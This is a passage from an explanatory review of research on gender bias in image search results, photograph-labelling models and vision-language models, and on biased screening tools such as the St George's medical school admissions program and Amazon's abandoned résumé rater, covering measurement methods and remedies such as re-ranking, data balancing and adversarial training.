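In *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*, Lam, Wojcik and colleagues (2018) made a similar comparison for the Pew Research Center, using a vision program to label the faces in over 10,000 pictures covering 105 jobs. Women made up 40% of the people shown, compared with 46% of the people employed in those jobs. The results showed too few women in 57% of the jobs and too many in 42%. Much of the shortfall came from ten jobs, in which women's share of the pictures was on average 33 percentage points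 below their share of the workers. The first woman also appeared further down the page than the first man, at position 3.7 on average compared with 2.0.

The 2013 search results exaggerated how much one gender dominated particular jobs, but the Pew results understated it. In 38% of the jobs, at least 80% of the workers were of one gender, but only 21% of the searches were that lopsided. Women were 2% of plumbers and 9% of the people in pictures of plumbers.

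The labelling program may explain some of this disagreement. It agreed with human labellers on 88% of a sample of real search results. Suppose it mistook 7% of the men for women and 7% of the women for men. If 2% of the pictured plumbers were women, the program would report nearly 9% women (0.02 × 0.93 + 0.98 × 0.07). Such errors make every job dominated by one gender look more mixed than it is. Human labellers probably made fewer of them, so the Pew results are not strong evidence that Google was softening stereotypes.

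### "CEO" and "CEO United States"

After the 2015 paper, Google claimed to have fixed the problem, according to the University of Washington. Feng and Shah (2022) tested that claim in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* by searching for ten jobs with and without the words "United States". They collected up to 200 pictures per query from Google, Baidu, Yandex and the South Korean engine Naver. Amazon's face-analysis software labelled the pictures, except for queries in which it found too few faces, which people labelled instead.

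The plain "CEO" search on Google now roughly matched the labour statistics, but almost everyone in the results for "CEO United States" was a man. If anything, naming the country should have brought the results closer to the American figures, because someone who types only "CEO" might want an executive from anywhere. The other three engines also gave different proportions of women when the researchers added the country. "CEO" and "chief executive officer" also returned clearly different shares of women.

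Shah's explanation is that search companies correct one query at a time, which he compares to whack-a-mole. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. "CEO United States" may also match different web pages, such as news stories about the heads of the largest companies. According to Lam and colleagues, women lead 4.8% of Fortune 500 companies but make up 28% of all American chief executives. Only the search companies could say how much each explanation contributes.

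All of these counts are at least four years old, and search results change constantly. A more recent audit, *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025), covers searches for candidates in the 2023 Swiss federal elections. Women made up about 39% of the people shown in both rounds of data collection, and even searches for female candidates returned as many men as women. This suggests that searches still tended to show more men in 2023, but these were searches for politicians' names, not occupations, so we can't infer from them what a search for "CEO" returns in 2026.

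### Where the skew comes from

One possible source of the bias is the society that produces the pictures. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in each country's main local language. They chose this word because it has a single form even in languages such as Spanish, where the word for a doctor depends on the doctor's gender. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis counted the men and women in the first 100 results.

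The first round of searches, in August 2021, covered 37 countries, and the second, three months later, covered 52. Men made up about 90% of the people shown in Hungary and Turkey, but only about half in Iceland and Finland. Searches in countries with more gender inequality, as measured by the World Economic Forum, tended to show more men. The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation between countries in the share of men shown.

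This connection is real but loose, and it doesn't show that inequality causes the skew. Countries also differ in how many web pages exist in their language and who writes them. The counts were also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the two rounds for the 30 countries included in both.

The medium may be another source, because a photograph of a doctor's face usually shows the doctor's gender, which a sentence can leave out. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues compared pictures and text for 3,495 kinds of people, from nurses to neighbours. They collected 349,500 Google images in August 2020, had three people judge the gender of each face, and scored each category from −1 (all female) to 1 (all male). For the text, they used a program that places words close together if they often occur in similar contexts, and measured whether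 each category was nearer to words like "she" or "he".

The average gender score was 0.14 for pictures and 0.03 for text. These numbers are hard to compare directly because the text score measures distances between words, not shares of people. However, the researchers got similar results when they scaled the text score differently. The comparison with the workforce is easier to interpret. Across 685 jobs, the average was 0.15 in the pictures, equivalent to 42.5% women, and 0.08 in labour statistics, equivalent to 46%.

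The pictures came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock-photo sites. Someone chose each picture, and people tend to choose ones that fit the stereotype. In another experiment by Kay and colleagues, participants picked one of eight pictures of workers for an imaginary business presentation. They were more likely to pick a person of the job's majority gender, even after the researchers allowed for how professional or attractive each person looked. They also rated sets of search results higher when the results fitted the stereotype. If a search engine learns from clicks, these preferences could make its results more stereotyped.

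User complaints may be a weak check on biased results. *Representativeness and face-ism* (2022), another paper on gender bias in image search, cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to notice when results are skewed.

### What the pictures do to viewers

People already know a good deal about who does common jobs. Kay and colleagues asked participants to estimate the percentage of women in various jobs, and the true figures explained 72% of the variation in their answers. Two weeks later, the same people saw search results in which the researchers had changed the proportion of women, then estimated again. With all three quantities written as shares between 0 and 1, the results fit this equation:

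new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × old estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the pictures

Someone who had originally said 30% would on average say about 31% after seeing only men and 38% after seeing only women. The paper's often-quoted figure of 7% is therefore the effect of changing the results from all men to all women. Realistic changes in search results would have a smaller effect, at least after a single viewing.

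Vlasceanu and Amodio found much larger effects for jobs that people knew nothing about. They showed 130 Americans mock search results for chandlers, drapers, perukers (wig makers) and lapidaries (gem cutters). For some of these jobs the pictures showed 90% men, as in the "person" results from Hungary, and for others they showed half men and half women. Participants then said a woman was more likely to have the job 31% of the time after seeing the mostly male pictures and 58% of the time after seeing the balanced ones. When they chose between a male and a female applicant, they were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman if they had seen the balanced pictures. In a later experiment with 128 people, the pictures showed either 90% men or 70% women, and this also changed whom participants hired.

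The hiring task did not closely resemble a real hiring decision. Participants saw a photograph of each applicant but no résumé, and chose immediately after viewing the search results. Each person also saw both kinds of results, so some may have guessed the purpose. Still, the contrast with Kay and colleagues' findings makes sense, because someone who has never heard of a peruker can judge the job only from the pictures. The effect may be strongest for people who are still learning what jobs exist, such as children, but these experiments tested only adults.

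Guilbeault and colleagues compared pictures with text in an experiment that 423 Americans completed. Participants in the picture group each looked up 22 jobs on Google Images and uploaded a picture of each one. Those in the text group used Google News and uploaded descriptions, while a control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated the gender they associated with each job from −1 to 1. These associations were 0.06 stronger in the picture group than in either of the other groups, which barely differed from each other. The difference was unusually large for "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 after text and −0.62 after pictures.

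The picture group also scored higher than the control group on an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how readily people link men with science and women with the liberal arts. The difference was still there three days later. But psychologists dispute how reliable this test is, and the picture group did not score significantly higher than the text group. The researchers treat this result as only suggestive.

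### Women who look younger than their colleagues

Image results can include the right number of women and still misrepresent their age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) reexamined the Google pictures from 2020 for age. Women appeared younger than men across the jobs and social roles studied, even though US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. The census has no figures that combine age and gender for single occupations, so the researchers compared whole industries. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but in the pictures the men looked older.

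The researchers then ran an experiment that 459 people completed. Participants found and uploaded a picture of someone doing each job, then estimated the average age of people who do it. Compared with a control group that had seen no pictures of workers, they guessed 1.75 years lower if they had uploaded a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher if they had uploaded one of a man. The pictures may not have caused the whole difference, because participants chose them, and someone who already thought of a job's workers as young may have been more inclined to pick a woman. People in the control group also gave a lower ideal hiring age for jobs they associated with women.

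### Re-ranking the results

The simplest remedy is to reorder the results without changing the search system. Feng and Shah tested three ways to do this. One swaps pictures at random, and another does the same but is less likely to move the most relevant ones. The third needs a gender label for every picture and a target, such as the share of women in the job. It keeps the top picture in place, then fills each following position with the next available picture of whichever gender is furthest below its target so far.

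Suppose the target is 28% women and the top picture shows a man. Women are at 0%, so the program moves the highest-ranked picture of a woman into second place. Women are now at 50%, so men fill third and fourth place. That brings women down to 25%, so fifth place goes to a woman, and the next woman appears in ninth place.

Feng and Shah scored the gap between the results and the labour statistics, averaged over all list lengths, with zero as a perfect match. For "CEO United States" on Google, the score was 0.172 originally, 0.144 after many random swaps and 0.021 with the target-based method. For "truck driver United States", random swaps raised the score from 0.056 to 0.088, while the target-based method lowered it to 0.007. Random swaps help when the few women are all near the bottom, but they can disturb an order that was already close to the target.

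Re-ranking can't add images of women that are missing from the list, and the target-based method depends on gender labels that are often wrong. Feng and Shah tried five commercial or free gender-detection programs and found only Amazon's acceptable, and only when it could find faces in enough of the pictures. They also didn't measure how relevant the new top results were, so it is unknown whether re-ranking made the results less relevant to users.

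### Changing what the search model learns

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, instead changed how a search system scores pictures. They worked with systems that turn a query and a picture into two lists of numbers and rank the pictures by how similar the lists are. For queries, they used captions from two public photograph collections, MS-COCO and Flickr30K, after replacing words like "man" and "girl" with neutral ones. They measured the bias of each set of results as

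Δ = (pictures of men − pictures of women) / (pictures of men + pictures of women)

and averaged it over all queries. A score of 0 means equal shares, and a score of 0.4 means 70% men.

Their first remedy, fair sampling, changes the training of SCAN, a system that learns from captioned photographs. For each caption, the training program compares the matching photograph with a wrong one and corrects the system unless the matching photograph scores higher by a set margin. Because the training photographs contain unequal numbers of men and women, the wrong photographs do too. Under fair sampling, when a caption mentions no gender, the program draws the wrong photograph from pictures of men half the time and from pictures of women the other half. It keeps the old procedure for captions that mention gender, so that a search for "a woman cooking" still finds women.

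At full strength, fair sampling reduced the bias score on Flickr30K by 22.5%, but it also made the system 10.9% less likely to place the right photograph in its top ten. The researchers therefore gave fair sampling a weight of 40% and the old procedure 60%.

Their other remedy, clipping, works on a trained system without retraining it. They applied it to CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI. As an invented example, suppose that the model represents each query and picture as a list of only two numbers. The first represents cooking, and the second is positive for men and negative for women. The query "a person is cooking" has a slight male association from the training data, so its list is (3, 1). A picture of a man cooking is also (3, 1), and one of a woman cooking is (3, −1). Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the lists, which gives the man's picture 1.0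 and the woman's 0.8. Clipping removes the second number, so both pictures score 1.0.

CLIP represented each picture and each query as a list of 500 numbers, none of which simply stood for gender. Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each number carried about the gender of the people in a picture, deleted the 100 that carried the most from every list, and ranked the pictures by the remaining 400. The table converts the bias scores for the top ten results into approximate shares of men among the pictures that showed only men or only women.

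| Remedy and photographs | Men, before → after | Right photograph in top ten, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sampling, MS-COCO | 63% → 62% | 91.0% → 90.9% |
| Fair sampling, Flickr30K | 70% → 68% | 79.1% → 77.7% |
| Clipping, MS-COCO | 63% → 60% | 88.0% → 86.0% |
| Clipping, Flickr30K | 68% → 65% | 93.6% → 91.3% |

(The MS-COCO rows are for tests with 1,000 pictures.) Both remedies lowered search performance only slightly by this measure, but they also removed little of the skew. Fair sampling had a larger effect on the top Flickr30K result, where the right photograph came first 35.8% of the time instead of 41.4%.

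The test may overstate how much users lose, because only the photograph the caption was written for counts as correct. If that photograph shows a man cooking, an equally good picture of a woman cooking counts as an error, even though the query specifies only a person.

Clipping more numbers makes the search much less accurate. When Wang and colleagues deleted 400 of the 500 numbers, the right MS-COCO photograph appeared in the top ten only 34.2% of the time. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, 2023) helps explain this loss of accuracy. Cues to gender are so widespread in collections of photographs that removing them all is largely infeasible, and a system may need some of them to recognise objects.

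The bias scores also have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues inferred the gender in each picture from words in its captions, so a man or woman could go uncounted if the caption left out gender. Hirota (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, warns more generally that incidental features of the pictures in collections like MS-COCO can distort measurements of gender bias. But clipping did well in a separate test on the occupation pictures from 2013, which people had labelled. The average gap between how closely pictures of men and pictures of women matched the job's name fell by 42%, though it grew for "doctor" and "police officer".

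### Which share would be right

Wang and colleagues aimed for equal shares, while Feng and Shah aimed to match the labour statistics. Judging the same results against these two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions, as these figures from Lam and colleagues' 2018 search show.

| Job | Women in pictures | Women in the job | Gap from workforce | Gap from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 10% | 28% | −18 points | −40 points |
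| General manager | 15% | 34% | −19 points | −35 points |
| Truck driver | 15% | 6% | +9 points | −35 points |
| Plumber | 9% | 2% | +7 points | −41 points |

Under both baselines, image results for executives and managers should show more women, so a search company could improve those results without deciding which baseline to use, but it has to choose one for truck drivers and plumbers. The choice hardly matters for a general query like "worker", since women made up 47.1% of employed Americans in 2025, according to labour statistics cited in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated pictures.

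The best argument for using the workforce as a baseline is that pictures inform people and so should be accurate. Someone who sees mostly male plumbers learns something true about plumbing. Kay and colleagues add that this baseline would require only small changes to most results and would hardly affect how users rate the results. However, as with pictures of robots, it would turn the present division of labour into a standard. It also requires deciding which workforce to use. The right figure for "CEO" could be 28% or 4.8%, depending on whether the user means all companies or only the largest. Lam and colleagues couldn't find comparable statistics for all 18 countries covered in another part of their study.

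The case for equal shares is that a word like "plumber" doesn't specify a gender, so the results shouldn't either. Balanced pictures could also weaken stereotypes, and the experiments with unfamiliar jobs give this some support. But a page on which half the plumbers are women overstates their real share by a factor of 25, and could make viewers think a barrier has gone when it remains. Kay and colleagues also expect users to rate such results as worse at first. If most of the available pictures of women in a job are caricatures, moving them up the page would also do representational harm.

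The third baseline is the stock of pictures on the web. The best argument for it is that a search engine is an index, so an engine whose results match the web has added no skew of its own. It is the only one of the three baselines that isolates the effect of the ranking, though outsiders can only approximate it. But under this baseline, skew already on the web doesn't count against a search engine, even though the engine need not reproduce it on its first page. Guilbeault told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that there are more pictures of men online, but plenty of both women and men in every occupation his team studied. A company that needs only twenty pictures for the first page could therefore show women and men in almost any proportion.

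## Labelling photographs of housework

Programs that label photographs are often trained on images from the web, so their training data can be skewed too. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training pictures of cooking. The trained model labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of the new pictures it identified as cooking. The paper introduced the term "bias amplification" and the first formal measure of it.

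### The cooking experiment

The photographs of activities came from imSitu, a collection with labels for the activity in each picture and the people and things involved. A picture of cooking might have the labels "woman" for the person cooking and "spatula" for the tool. Zhao and colleagues dropped activities that people rarely perform, such as wagging, which left 212 activities and about 60,000 pictures. They ran a second experiment on MS-COCO, whose labels name objects, and inferred gender from the words "man" and "woman" in its captions.

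They measured skew by counting how often each activity (or object) o appears with each gender g:

b(o, g) = count(o, g) / [count(o, woman) + count(o, man)]

A score above 0.5 means that the activity leans toward that gender. The researchers calculated the scores once from the training labels and once from the model's answers for new pictures. Amplification is the average change in the score of the favoured gender, over all N activities:

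amplification = (1/N) × Σ [b_model(o, g) − b_train(o, g)], for every pair with b_train(o, g) > 0.5

For cooking alone, this is 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17, or 17 percentage points. (The paper's abstract describes the same change as a rise from 33% to 68%, which are roughly the gaps between women's and men's shares.)

The average amplification was much smaller, at 0.050 for imSitu's activities and 0.036 for MS-COCO's objects. It was 0.072 for activities in which one gender accounted for more than 70% of the training pictures. Men were 40% of the people serving in the training pictures but only 12% in the model's answers, while their share of the people tuning something rose from 88% to 100%. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, so cooking is not a typical case.

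### Why an unsure model relies on the setting

The model scores each combination of activity and person and outputs the one with the highest score. The scores depend on features of the whole picture, including the stove and the counter, and on a constant that training adjusts. Because two thirds of the cooks in the training pictures are women, training raises the score for "woman, cooking" relative to "man, cooking". A clearly visible face can outweigh this difference, but the model may label a man seen from behind as a woman.

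The odds that a cook in the training data is a woman are 2 to 1, so a model that followed Bayes' rule exactly would answer "man" only if what the picture showed was more than twice as likely with a man as with a woman. Suppose that the cook's gender is hidden in a share u of the pictures and obvious in the rest. The model gets the obvious ones right and labels every hidden cook a woman, as in the invented example of vacuuming. Women then make up u + (1 − u) × 0.67 of its answers, which comes to 0.84 when u is about 0.52. Real pictures give partial clues, but hiding the cook's gender in about half of them would be enough to produce the result for cooking.

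Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, provide more direct evidence because they hid the people in the pictures. They trained a network to identify the objects and the people's gender in MS-COCO pictures with the people visible, obscured by noise, or fully covered. They then measured how much the objects shifted the network's prediction toward the gender that usually appears with them. The shift rose from 2.7 percentage points with the people visible to 4.3 with noise and 4.9 with full covering, though the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

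Choosing the most likely answer can't be the only cause of amplification, though. If a model only turned a 67% probability of "woman" into a definite answer, its probabilities would still average 67%. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020) reports that on imSitu, for most activities, the probabilities were more skewed toward the stereotype than the training data even before the model chose an answer.

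### Matching the training ratios

Zhao and colleagues' remedy keeps the trained model but changes how it selects labels. Across all the new pictures, the proportion of men among the people labelled as doing each activity must stay within 5 percentage points of the proportion in the training data. This proportion can't be calculated from a single picture, so the program has to choose the labels for all of them together.

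The program first labels every picture and counts the men and women for each activity. If it has labelled too many of the people cooking as women, it shifts all the scores for cooking slightly toward "man", labels the pictures again and recounts, for up to 100 rounds. The labels with the closest scores change first. If a picture scores 2.0 for "woman" and 1.9 for "man", a shift of 0.2 reverses the label, but if the scores are 5.0 and 1.0, the label stays the same. The program has no access to the true labels of the new pictures, and its corrections rely on the assumption that they have the same proportions as the training data.

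| Test pictures | Amplification, before → after | Ratios outside the 5-point limit | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu | 0.042 → 0.025 | 149 → 102 of 212 activities | 24.14% → 24.01% |
| MS-COCO | 0.040 → 0.021 | 38 → 16 of 66 objects | 45.40% → 45.38% |

The remedy removed 40% of the amplification on imSitu and 47% on MS-COCO. For cooking, it raised men's share from 16% to 20%, well short of the 28% that the rule required. Recognition scores barely fell, but this is weak evidence that the changed answers were right. The MS-COCO score covers only objects, and the imSitu score covers every role in a picture, so a wrong gender has little or no effect on either.

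Even if the method had worked perfectly, 67% of the cooks would still have been labelled as women. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, points out that removing amplification reduces a bias only to its level in the training set, and *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd* (2018) makes the same criticism of this method specifically. The 67% might reflect who cooks, which pictures people post, or what annotators assumed about a blurred figure, and the method would preserve it in each case.

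There is still a good argument for this target in labelling photographs. If 67% of the cooks in the new pictures are women, an error-free labeller will report that share, and one that reports equal shares must mislabel some people. Wang and Russakovsky note that a perfectly accurate model has zero amplification but would fail a test that demanded equal shares. They add that this reasoning holds only if the true answer is known and is also the answer people want. It fails for predictions of crime based on arrest records.

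### Ovens, keyboards and a threshold

Wang and Russakovsky also found faults in the 2017 measure. For example, it doesn't account for the overall numbers of men and women in the collection. In MS-COCO, men appear in 56% of the pictures with an oven, so the measure treats ovens as male. But men make up about 71% of the people in the collection, so they appear with ovens less often than their overall share would suggest. The trained model reduced men's share by another 10 points. This strengthened the association between women and ovens but counted as a reduction in bias under the measure.

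Equally bad errors can also get very different scores. Suppose 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men are cooking, and two models each make 10 mistakes that fit the stereotype. One model misses all 10 men who are cooking, so women's share of the cooks rises from 40/50 to 40/40 and amplification is 0.20. The other wrongly labels the 10 remaining women as cooking, so women's share rises to 50/60 and amplification is only 0.033.

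A high score also doesn't show which label the model got wrong. Men's share of the pictures with keyboards rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the model's predictions. The model could have predicted keyboards that weren't there in pictures of men, or it could have labelled women at keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky checked the true labels and found the second error. The model predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men, but it labelled the person as a man in 78% of the pictures with keyboards, compared with 70% in the training data.

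They therefore proposed a measure with two scores, one for how the setting affects the gender label and one for how gender affects the other labels. It treats an object and a gender as associated only if they appear together more often than their overall frequencies predict. Researchers have since proposed alternatives, including the one in *DPA* (2024), whose tests included balanced and unbalanced sets of imSitu pictures.

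The 2017 MS-COCO model called 75.6% of the people men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky raised the score needed for the answer "man" until the overall share was right, without considering any particular object. This reduced amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, their most damaging result for the original findings. Zhao and colleagues' much more elaborate method reduced it only to 0.021. Most MS-COCO objects appear more often with men, so a general habit of answering "man" looks like amplification of many separate stereotypes. That habit is a poor explanation for the imSitu results, where errors went both ways, with cooking and serving moving toward women and tuning toward men.

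For many uses, a developer could avoid the problem by having the program use the word "person". Wang and Russakovsky recommend considering this first, because a model that never names a gender can't infer one from objects such as an oven. They also found that training a model to get gender right can have side effects. Equalizer, a captioning model trained this way, corrected the gender in some captions but then made stereotyped mistakes about the rest of the scene.

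### Balancing the photographs

An obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers of women and men for each activity. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), using models that named only activities or objects. These models never named gender, so the 2017 measure did not apply. Instead, the researchers trained a second program to guess a person's gender from the labels alone. If the labels are "fork" and "plate", for example, "woman" is the better guess. The program would be right 50% of the time if the labels contained no information about gender.

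They compared its success on the model's output with its success on the true labels, after adding random errors to the labels until they were as inaccurate as the output. If the model's mistakes were also random, the two results should match, so any greater success on the model's output counts as amplification.

| Training pictures | Gender guessed from true labels | From model's output | From equally inaccurate labels | Amplification |
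|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, all 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced, 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 points |
| MS-COCO, all 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 points |
| MS-COCO, balanced, 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 points |

After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the models' outputs still revealed a great deal, and amplification did not fall. Balancing also meant discarding nearly three quarters of the MS-COCO pictures, and the model's score for recognising objects dropped from 53.8 to 42.9.

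Wang and colleagues' explanation is that people can balance a collection only for features they have labelled. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in those pictures but are not labelled. The model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men in pictures generally, the model will then wrongly report cooking in more pictures of women than of men. The child acts as a proxy, like the women's college in the hiring example.

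The size of the amplification is less certain than the finding that balancing failed. The guessing program received the model's raw scores for each label, but only a yes or no for each true label. Raw scores contain more information, which may account for part of the gap. But this difference was the same before and after balancing, so it doesn't explain why the gap remained.

### Removing gender cues during training

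Wang and colleagues then tried to make the network discard information about gender, using a method called adversarial training. Partway through the network, a second program, the critic, looks at the numbers that represent the picture and tries to guess the person's gender. Training improves the critic's guesses while pushing the main network to minimise

(error in naming the activity) − λ × (critic's error in guessing gender)

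The minus sign lowers the network's loss when its representations make the critic less accurate. A larger λ removes more of the gender cues, but it may also remove more of the information needed to recognise the activity.

With the critic near the end of the network, amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points on MS-COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while recognition scores dropped by 1.2 and 2.3 points. On imSitu, covering people with black boxes reduced amplification less, to 10.1 points, and cut the recognition score much more, from 40.1 to 22.8, because a box also hides posture and whatever the person is holding. In a version that altered the picture itself, the network learned to obscure faces, clothing and sometimes whole people, while tending to leave useful objects visible.

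Adversarial training didn't remove all the gender cues. A newly trained program still guessed gender correctly about 65% of the time on MS-COCO and 63% on imSitu. These figures are lower bounds, because a better program might find more cues. Combining adversarial training with balanced data reduced amplification to 2.5 and 4.6 points, but lowered accuracy much more.

Wang and colleagues also used their test on Zhao and colleagues' remedy of matching the training ratios. On MS-COCO, amplification went from 12.9 to 13.2 points, so the method that had halved the bias on another measure did not reduce it on this one. Both results are possible because adjusting the total number of men and women can correct a ratio while gender remains just as easy to predict from the labels of individual pictures.

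### Balancing and filtering web-scale data

Vision-language models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures, too many for people to label. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used software to label the perceived gender of about 200 million people pictured in one such collection. They then calculated the share of women in pictures whose captions used each of about 2,000 words for kinds of people. These shares explained 60–70% of the variation in gender bias between words, both in CLIP models trained on the collection and in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which learned from similar data. They suggest that indirect links, like the one through children, may account for some of the rest.

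Balancing data on this scale has worked better than it did with imSitu. For *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues trained over 150 models. For some of them, a program first removed about 10% of the training examples to weaken the links between gender and occupations. One test gave a model a picture of a man and one of a woman and had it pick the one showing, say, a nurse. The largest gap for any occupation between how often it picked the man and how often it picked the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of pictures, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on another. This time accuracy rose slightly, apparently because the researchers had also filtered out pictures whose captions didn't match.

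They also tried to deal with proxies for gender. A model might associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, even if the pictures of pilots are balanced. Breaking the links between gender and a list of such proxies made models less likely to guess "man" for pictures with no visible person. But it made the links between gender and occupations harder to remove, probably because the program could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

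Google used these balancing techniques in a released model. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that the previous version preferred "men" to "women" for random objects 85.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the new version of the same size. Other parts of the training had also changed, so balancing may not explain the whole improvement, and a test with random objects doesn't show whether the model still associates cooking with women.

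Developers filter data for quality more often than for balance, and there is conflicting evidence on how this affects bias. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 models and found more bias in those trained on filtered data, and the most in those trained on a family of datasets called DFN. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 models and found that filtered data made them more resistant to misleading cues. One of the DFN datasets came first in their hair-colour recognition test, where blond men were usually the hardest cases.

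Ghate and colleagues tested whether a model associated some groups more closely than others with pleasant words and pictures, while Sarridis and colleagues counted a model's errors on the group it handled worst. Filtering may well help a model recognise what is in a picture without making its associations fairer. The test used by Sarridis and colleagues is more relevant to housework, because the 2017 model's fault was that it inferred who the cook was from the kitchen. They found no reliable benefit from larger models when a picture contained two misleading cues at once.

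Recent models seem to have largely overcome that fault when the person is easy to see. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) had six of them caption MS-COCO photographs that each showed one person whose gender was clear. Each model's gender error rates for men and women differed by less than 2 percentage points, and for five of the six the difference was less than 1 point. Captions that mentioned no gender counted as correct.

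The same models did much worse when they had to choose between "his" and "her" in sentences about pictured workers, such as a doctor with a patient. MiniCPM's error rate was 45 points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5's was 36 points higher for men. Adding examples to the prompt could reverse a bias without retraining. On sentences about a worker and an object, such as a doctor's stethoscope, MiniCPM's error rate was 28 points higher for women. With eight examples that all showed women, it was 27 points higher for men.

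## Hiring and admissions tools trained on past decisions

A program that mislabels a cook mostly does representational harm, but one that screens applications can also do allocative harm by denying people a job or a university place. Developers often build screening programs from records of earlier decisions, and the programs then copy any mistakes the earlier selectors made. An early case, at a London medical school, predates modern machine learning.

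### A program that agreed with the panel

In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School received about 2,500 applications a year and rejected three quarters of them without an interview. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the readers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, then wrote a program to imitate them. He wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between human readers.

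Franglen fitted the rules by hand. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *BMJ*, describes how the program was adjusted until its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's grades. Modern training software does much the same thing automatically, using past decisions as labels. In 1979 both the program and the panel assessed the school's applicants, and by 1982 the program was doing all of the initial screening.

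The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Higher scores made an interview less likely, and the program could add 15 points for a non-European name and added 3 on average for being a woman. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered this in November 1986, when he saw an administrator using the program and asked for one applicant's sex and race to be changed. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that the applicant scored 19 as a white man, which would have earned an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

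Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which published its findings in February 1988. The commission concluded that the school had discriminated by race and sex, and that as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year might have missed an interview for that reason alone. The school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), and offered places to three people it had rejected.

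The school's administrators had taken the close agreement in 1979 as proof that the program could replace the panel. But agreement with the panel shows only that a program copies the panel's decisions, including its prejudices. Suppose the panel would have turned down the same 60 people out of 2,000. A program without the penalties would have disagreed with the panel about all 60, lowering its agreement by 3 percentage points, so the fairer program would have scored lower on the school's test.

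Staff missed several chances to stop it. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When internal reviewers later noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen said that they came from data on earlier admissions and would have only marginal effects. The rules did come from that data, but that didn't justify keeping them.

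Going back to human selectors would not have solved the problem. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, even after the researchers allowed for qualifications and some other differences. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests selectors were reacting to the names. One advantage of the program at St George's was that the commission could read the penalties in it.

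### What Reuters reported about Amazon

Outsiders know about Amazon's résumé tool mainly from one Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). Its sources were five anonymous people familiar with the project, who said that a team had been working since 2014 on programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data covered ten years of applications, most of them from men.

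By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring models' ratings for technical jobs favoured men. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but the sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't sort people in other discriminatory ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

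Amazon declined to comment on the technical problems and said its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". The sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that they had looked at them. The report gives no figures for the size of the penalties and does not identify any woman who lost a job because of them.

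Amazon ended the project because of the tool's inaccuracy as well as its gender bias. The models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and according to the sources, Amazon shut the project down when the results were close to random.

### How ordinary words give away gender

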